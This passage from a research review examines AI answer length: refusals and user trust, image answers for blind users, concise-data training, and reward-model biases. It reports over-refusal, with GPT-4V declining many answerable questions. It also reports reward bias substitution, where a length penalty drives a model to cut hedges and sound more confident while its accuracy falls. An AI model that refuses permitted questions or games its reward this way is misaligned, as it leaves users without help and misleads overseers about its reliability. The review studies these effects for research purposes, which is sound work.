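A refusal is the most cautious answer a model can give. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared refusals with right and wrong answers in an experiment with 599 people. Each participant rated 18 responses from a system that never, occasionally or often refused. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the responses, including deliberately false ones.

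People were most satisfied with right answers, less with wrong ones, and least with refusals. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, so they had noticed at least some of the errors. Giving a reason for refusing, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent.

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that admitting its limits makes a model more credible when it does answer. Participants rated the answers of systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. People with a strong need for definite answers judged the refusing systems more harshly and were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

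The refusals in this experiment offered no partial answer. A reply like the one about the dogwood, which admitted doubt but gave a best guess and advice on pruning, might have pleased people more. The results still suggest that preference training that rewards whatever satisfies users most will teach a model to invent an answer when it should decline.

### When the reader cannot see the photograph

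Blind users have to judge an answer about a photograph mostly by its wording. Huh and colleagues first surveyed eight blind or low vision people, who compared crowd workers' answers of a word or two with longer ones by experienced describers. The participants generally preferred the long answers, but ranked the short ones higher when the question was about a single attribute, such as the colour of a T-shirt.

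In the main study, 20 blind or low vision people and 20 sighted people compared answers from the describers, GPT-4V and Gemini. Some of the sighted participants saw the photographs, and some of the blind participants received a short description of them. Every group ranked the describers and GPT-4V above Gemini, often because their answers contained more information. Gemini's answers averaged 16 words, compared with 73 for GPT-4V.

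Blind participants nevertheless rated Gemini's answers as more relevant. They saw no use in GPT-4V describing a shirt's surroundings when the question was about the shirt's colour. They also found GPT-4V's frequent remarks about blurry photographs repetitive, except when the blur explained why the model could not answer.

In interviews, blind participants said that extensive detail made an answer seem more correct, while expressions of uncertainty made it seem less so. Gemini's answers gave little detail but seldom expressed uncertainty, so participants trusted them too. They rated the plausibility of the answers at 0.84 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ratings were high for all three sources. Sighted people who could see the photographs, however, rated Gemini's answers as significantly less correct than the others.

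Short answers can also mislead if they leave out doubt that readers need to know about. When Huh and colleagues instructed Gemini to decline if a photograph was too poor, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 14% to 51%, and its accuracy score rose from 0.46 to 0.55. GPT-4V's accuracy stayed at 0.68 with the same instruction.

GPT-4V may also have been less over-cautious than the study's count of sentence types suggests. By that count, it declined to answer 59% of the unanswerable questions and 38% of the answerable ones. In a separate test, it declined 82% of the unanswerable questions, and the test's other figures imply that it declined about 25% of the answerable ones. The labels are also open to dispute, because the describers answered 99 of the 230 questions that crowd workers had labelled unanswerable.

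### Telling the reader what to doubt

In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tried to give people who can't see an image a better basis for trusting a model's answers about it. In one example, a model answers that a photograph was taken at noon, and its explanation mentions a clock and the shadows. The right answer is afternoon, but the explanation sounds convincing to someone who can't see the picture.

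The researchers give each explanation two scores. Visual fidelity is the share of its visual details that a second model confirms in the image. Contrastiveness is how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with all the options:

contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all answers.

The explanation about noon scores 0.50 for visual fidelity because the second model rejects some of its details. It scores 0.57 for contrastiveness because it never gives the time on the clock and so supports "afternoon" almost as well. The product is about 0.29, which gives the reader reason to be careful.

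Participants in the user study judged whether a model's answer was right from the question, the answer and the explanation. On a set of questions that require general knowledge, also showing them the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points, excluding "unsure" responses. It also cut the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points and the rate at which they rejected right ones by 5.3 points.

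Relabelling the number as general "AI confidence" made little difference, but scores that matched the model's real accuracy more closely helped people more. A single informative number therefore helped in a way that the explanation alone had not, and it added almost no text.

The participants could not see the images, but they were online workers rather than people recruited for being blind. On questions from blind users, the scores also failed to distinguish GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones. He et al. attribute this mainly to strict reference answers that caused valid replies to be marked wrong, so flaws in word matching can also distort research on trust.

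### Lost time

Long answers plausibly waste users' time, but this is largely untested. Borisov and colleagues argue that extra reading and scrolling can reduce satisfaction and trust, especially when the task is simple. Their own test involves no users, but they cite research in which users often preferred short answers for simple tasks and chatbots that demanded less mental effort left people with more positive attitudes.

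The 200 or so extra words in GPT-4.1's reply about the tree bark would take about 50 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. That delay is minor for someone worried about one tree, but it adds up for someone who asks about photographs all day. The closest evidence that users notice the extra time is the blind participants' complaints about repeated remarks on image quality.

Dongre and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that an elaborate answer can hide the main advice and lead a farmer or gardener to apply the wrong treatment. To test this, researchers would have to give people the same advice at two lengths, then record how long they read, whether they could say what to do, and what they did. None of these experiments did this with farmers, gardeners or patients.

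## Can models be made brief without losing information?

Developers can make vision-language models much briefer on questions with short answers without losing accuracy. This is largely untested for open-ended advice, such as what to do about a diseased plant. Any remedy has to be judged by both how much text it removes and how much useful content is lost. For instance, changing the training formula so that it no longer discouraged stopping made LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions a quarter shorter, but they mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the photographs.

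### Training on concise data

Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, compared 14 models of about 1 to 4 billion parameters on 20 visual tests. The researchers work at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Three of the models learned from a public collection of images and text that the company had curated to favour concise, correct answers. Three more learned from the uncurated collection, with the same language models and training procedure. The other eight came from outside developers. These are the results for the largest models:

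| Model | Average tokens per response | Accuracy | Trillions of operations per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated 4B | 32.5 | 0.691 | 0.41 |
| Uncurated 4B | 59.6 | 0.549 | 0.96 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 85.4 | 0.658 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 108.9 | 0.719 | 1.30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1,284 | 0.704 | 14.58 |

The last column estimates computing cost. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, so the cost of a correct answer is

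2 × N × average tokens / accuracy.

For the curated model, this is 2 × 4.4 billion × 32.5 / 0.691 ≈ 0.41 trillion. The figure for Qwen3.5-4B is 35 times as large, though its accuracy is only 1.3 points higher.

That comparison is a poor guide to the length of the answers users see, because the token counts include reasoning, and Qwen3.5-4B reasons at length by default. Qwen3-VL-4B is a fairer comparison. It was the most accurate of the 14 models, and it used about three times as many tokens per correct answer as the curated model.

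Most of the tests also call for a letter, a number or a few words. The curated 4B model had a median response of three tokens and wrote at length only when asked for a caption. The researchers found no genuine refusals in about 81,000 of its responses, so refusals do not explain its brevity.

### Comparing answers of the same length

Short answers might be easier to score, which would make the curated models look more accurate than they are. To check this, Leavitt and colleagues fitted a regression to about a million responses from the curated and uncurated models. It predicts the chance that a response is correct, given its length, the test it comes from, the model's size and whether the training data were curated. They then compared the predictions for curated and uncurated models with the other three factors held fixed.

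With length held equal in a regression, the curated models were right 17.55 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 21.8). The gap was 17.1 points without that adjustment, so differences in length explain almost none of it. The regression does not show that brevity made the models more accurate, because curation changed the content of the training data as well as its length, and better content could account for the whole gain.

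Much of the gain also comes from tasks other than answering questions. Four of the 18 tests in this analysis require the model to mark an object with a box or a point, and the uncurated 4B model often failed to produce a valid box. Its average deficit was 20.7 points across all 18 tests but 10.9 across the other 14.

The curated 4B model's advantage at equal length did not hold against Qwen3-VL-4B, which was 4.5 points more accurate when the regression held length fixed. The researchers could not make this comparison for Qwen3.5-4B, because only 2.2% of its responses fell within the curated model's usual range of lengths.

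### Where longer responses still pay

Leavitt and colleagues sorted the tests into eight groups to see where Qwen3.5's reasoning helped. At 2 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 beat the curated model by at least two points in four groups, with its largest lead, 17.1 points, in mathematics. At 4 billion, it kept a lead of at least two points only in reading text and documents, where it was 2.9 points ahead. The curated model led by at least two points in counting, charts, spatial questions and locating objects.

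The researchers conclude that reasoning helps in fewer areas as models grow. But the larger Qwen3.5 model scored 64.1% on the mathematics test, compared with 71.4% for the smaller one, so part of the change reflects the larger model's weaker performance. Its 95th-percentile response length was 2,024 tokens, just under the common limit of 2,048, so the limit may have lowered its score by cutting off some responses before they reached an answer.

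Extra words without reasoning did not improve accuracy. The uncurated models wrote more than the curated ones and were less accurate in all eight groups at both sizes.

The concise and reasoning models also made different mistakes. In counting, the curated 4B model was right 93.9% of the time. Qwen3.5-4B corrected 53.3% of its errors but got 7.8% of its correct answers wrong, so the net difference was

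0.533 × 6.1 − 0.078 × 93.9 ≈ −4.1 points.

A system could be more accurate than either model if it could identify in advance which questions the concise model was likely to miss and reasoned only about those.

Whether a longer caption scores better depends on the test. CAPability takes an object that is in the image and checks whether the caption mentions it, so extra claims don't lower the score. DetailCaps splits the caption into claims and checks them against human-written captions, so each extra claim can lower the score if it is wrong. Suppose a photograph contains ten objects. A caption that names five of them correctly has a recall of 50% and a precision of 100%, while one that names eight correctly and invents two has 80% for both.

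Qwen3.5-2B led the curated model by 13.1 points on CAPability and trailed it by 10.2 on DetailCaps. At 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5's lead was 6.7 points and its deficit was 3.2. The 3.2-point deficit depends on the researchers' scoring rule, which passed a caption if the references supported at least 70% of its claims. By the average share of supported claims, Qwen3.5-4B was the most precise of all 14 models.

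The captions also provide the study's best evidence that a model can drop words without dropping information. The curated 2B model's captions averaged 993 characters and the uncurated model's 2,449. The references supported 83.3% of the claims in the short captions and 81.5% in the long ones, and the average number of hallucinated mentions was 1.98 and 2.45. If those mentions are the unsupported claims, the captions contained about

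1.98 / (1 − 0.833) ≈ 12 and 2.45 / (1 − 0.815) ≈ 13

checkable claims. The shorter captions thus made nearly as many claims in about 40% of the space. These are rough estimates from averages, and the judge compared the captions with other captions rather than with the images.

### Training on experts' answers

Models can also be trained on experts' replies, which show what a useful answer contains as well as how long it is. Dongre and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models on the training portion of *MIRAGE* and report gains. The 3-billion-parameter version correctly identified up to 28.4% of the plants, pests and diseases that appeared in its training data, but only 14.6% of those that did not.

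A model trained on experts' answers can learn to give a verdict and a reason as an expert does, yet still not recognise the disease in the photograph. A higher parsimony score after such training would not prove that the answers had become briefer, because the rubric also rewards usable advice.

### Removing length from a reward

Preference training can lengthen answers because reward models learn to score length as well as quality. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, corrected five text-only reward models without retraining them. They started with correct solutions to school mathematics problems, which averaged 171 words, and had a language model rewrite each one at greater length, to an average of 477 words. A reward model turns each solution into a list of numbers, h, before it calculates a score. Subtracting the average list for concise solutions from the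 average for verbose ones gives a direction, p, that represents length. With p scaled to length 1, the correction is

h′ = h − (p · h) p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. The reward model then calculates its score from h′.

Suppose a reward model adds up a part for correctness and a part for length, and penalises long solutions:

| Solution | Correctness part | Length part | Score before | Score after |
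|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and correct | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Verbose and correct | 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Concise and wrong | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Before the correction, the wrong solution beats the verbose correct one. Afterwards, both correct solutions beat it.

Fein and colleagues measured how often each real reward model scored a correct solution above a wrong one, before and after the correction:

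| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of these models, had the familiar bias towards long solutions, and its accuracy fell to about chance once it could no longer rely on length. The newer models had the opposite bias. They often scored a wrong solution above a long correct one because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for length.

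The rise from 56.2% to 75.5% therefore came from removing a penalty on length. Removing it made the reward model fairer to long answers, so training a language model on the corrected scores would encourage brevity less. The correction worked differently on a broader set of responses, where it raised the correlation between AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores and length from 0.37 to 0.44.

The same method reduced a bias against hedging. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers, the rate at which the reward models scored them above wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6 points. After the correction, the hedge lowered that rate by no more than 1.8 points for any of the five models.

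The corrected models also became more selective about hedges. On exam questions that Skywork-Llama-8B could judge correctly, the correction reduced how often it preferred the plain correct answer to the hedged one from 99.7% to 65.4%. On questions that it had judged wrongly, the rate fell from 98.6% to 33.7%. A reward like this could teach a language model to hedge when it is unsure, but Fein and colleagues did not test this by training one.

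### When fixing length causes another fault

Several members of the same team did train a language model with a correction for length, and it became less accurate. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B, a text-only model, on the reward

R − λ × tokens / 100,

where R is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used values of 0, 4 and 8 for λ and repeated each run four times. As the penalty rose to its maximum, the results changed as follows:

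| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes in both.

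When one shortcut stops raising a model's score, training may push the model towards another, an effect Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Hedges are an obvious thing to cut. At λ = 8, dropping a 12-token hedge reduces the length penalty by 8 × 12 / 100 = 0.96 points, and reward models also tend to score confident wording higher.

Substitution may not explain all of the lost accuracy, since confidence rose by only four points while trivia accuracy fell by fifteen. Shorter responses may also have left this small model with fewer tokens to work out its answers. Cutting a sixth of the tokens reduced the number of correct trivia answers by about a quarter.

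Developers often test a correction on a fixed set of existing answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Training leads the model to write new kinds of answers that the fixed set may not contain.

The researchers found the same gap when they re-examined an earlier correction for length. The correction cut the average correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they used one of the corrected reward models to choose the best of several solutions to math problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

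They recommend measuring the correctness, confidence and flattery of the answers that result from the corrected reward, as well as their length. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out a substitution.

### Rewarding true claims one clause at a time

A model can also become brief by leaving out true statements. Long, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Saying Less*, 2026) found this when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to stop mentioning objects that were not in the image. If one score covers the whole response, a single invented object also penalizes every true statement around it, so the safest policy is to make few claims.

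Their method, SCAPO, scores each clause separately. It relies on 5,000 photographs with labels for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object. In the version they tested, a clause earns

- −1 if it mentions any absent object,
- +1 if it mentions at least one present object for the first time and no absent ones,
- 0 if it only repeats objects already mentioned, and
- −0.1 if it mentions none of the listed objects.

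Suppose a photograph shows a woman at a table with a cup, and there is no dog.

| Clause | Reward |
|---|---|
| A woman sits at a table, | +1 |
| holding a cup, | +1 |
| while a dog sleeps nearby. | −1 |
| The woman is smiling, | 0 |
| which creates a cosy mood. | −0.1 |

Training slightly penalizes the last clause, about the dog, but not the two before it. The last clause is the kind of filler that captioning prompts are meant to prevent.

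On AMBER, a test of image descriptions, SCAPO raised the share of objects covered from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the share of false mentions barely changed (4.9% and 4.8%). On the expanded set of labels, coverage rose from 50.5% to 69.6% and false mentions fell from 11.8% to 9.4%.

A separate judge counted the facts in detailed descriptions. The original model averaged 41.6 facts per description. GRPO and DAPO, two standard methods that score the whole response, reduced the average to 31.7 and 24.3, respectively, while SCAPO kept it at about the original level.

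SCAPO therefore protects information when training removes errors, but it is not designed to make answers brief. A clause that names three new objects gets the same +1 as a clause that names one, so the reward does not favour putting more information in each clause. The reward also does not depend on a question. If a gardener asked about white patches on a leaf, a clause about the pot could get +1, while "it is hard to tell the cause from this photograph" would lose 0.1. Adapting the method to questions would require labels showing which claims help the asker and which doubts are justified by the photograph.

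### Asking for a shorter answer

Users and developers can also ask for brevity without retraining the model. OpenAI's models have separate settings for the amount of reasoning and the length of the visible answer. The reasoning-effort setting affects how much the model reasons before it answers. Raising it from medium, the default, to high multiplies the output by 1.6, according to Leavitt and colleagues. The verbosity setting, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, makes the visible answer shorter or longer. Someone who wants a short verdict on a tree needs low verbosity but may still want the model to reason at length.

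A fixed setting for answer length applies to every question, although giving a recipe takes more words than naming the colour of a shirt. A prompt can be more specific, but models do not always follow it, and instructions about an answer's form can unintentionally remove content.

*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) found that trivial rules can make language models' answers less comprehensive, even when the rules don't ask for brevity. The study tested seven instruction-tuned models on 40 text-only questions, adding rules such as a ban on commas, bullet points or the word "the". Ratings of comprehensiveness fell by 14–48%, depending on the model. In one example, a ban on commas cut Llama-3.1-8B's answer from 685 tokens to 297.

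Raters can mistake length for quality, so the researchers also listed the factual claims in a sample of unrestricted answers and checked which ones appeared in the restricted answers. On average, 49.8% of the claims did. The rules did not cause all of this loss, because a second unrestricted answer would also omit some of the first one's claims. Some of the missing claims may also have been padding. But ten human evaluators, who did not know which answers were restricted, marked the restricted answers down more for missing information than for style. Answers written under the ban on bullet points kept 89% of their length but only 58% of the claims, which suggests that shorter length does not fully explain the loss.

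The models could write fuller answers under the same rules. When Llama-3.1-8B answered freely and then rewrote its answer without commas or without "the", the rewritten answer kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when the model followed the rule from the start. Mistral-7B improved from 52% to 91%, and Qwen-2.5-7B from 13% to 59%. Versions without instruction tuning showed no consistent loss. The researchers infer that instruction tuning ties a model's knowledge to a familiar style of answer, so banning part of that style also disrupts the content.

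The finding matters for brevity prompts because many of them include rules like these. Telling the most fragile model to leave out an opener such as "Certainly!" reduced comprehensiveness by 40%. Developers could easily miss such a loss if they score each answer in isolation. An LLM judge measured an average drop of 3.5% when it scored answers that way, but a drop of 23% when it compared restricted and unrestricted answers side by side.

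The rewriting experiment suggests that a safer way to get a short answer is to let the model draft freely, then have it cut the draft down to what the asker needs. The researchers tested rewriting to satisfy rules about form, not to shorten answers, and they used no images, so this is only a plausible extension of their work. It would save the reader time but would not save computation, since the model would write the long answer before the short one.
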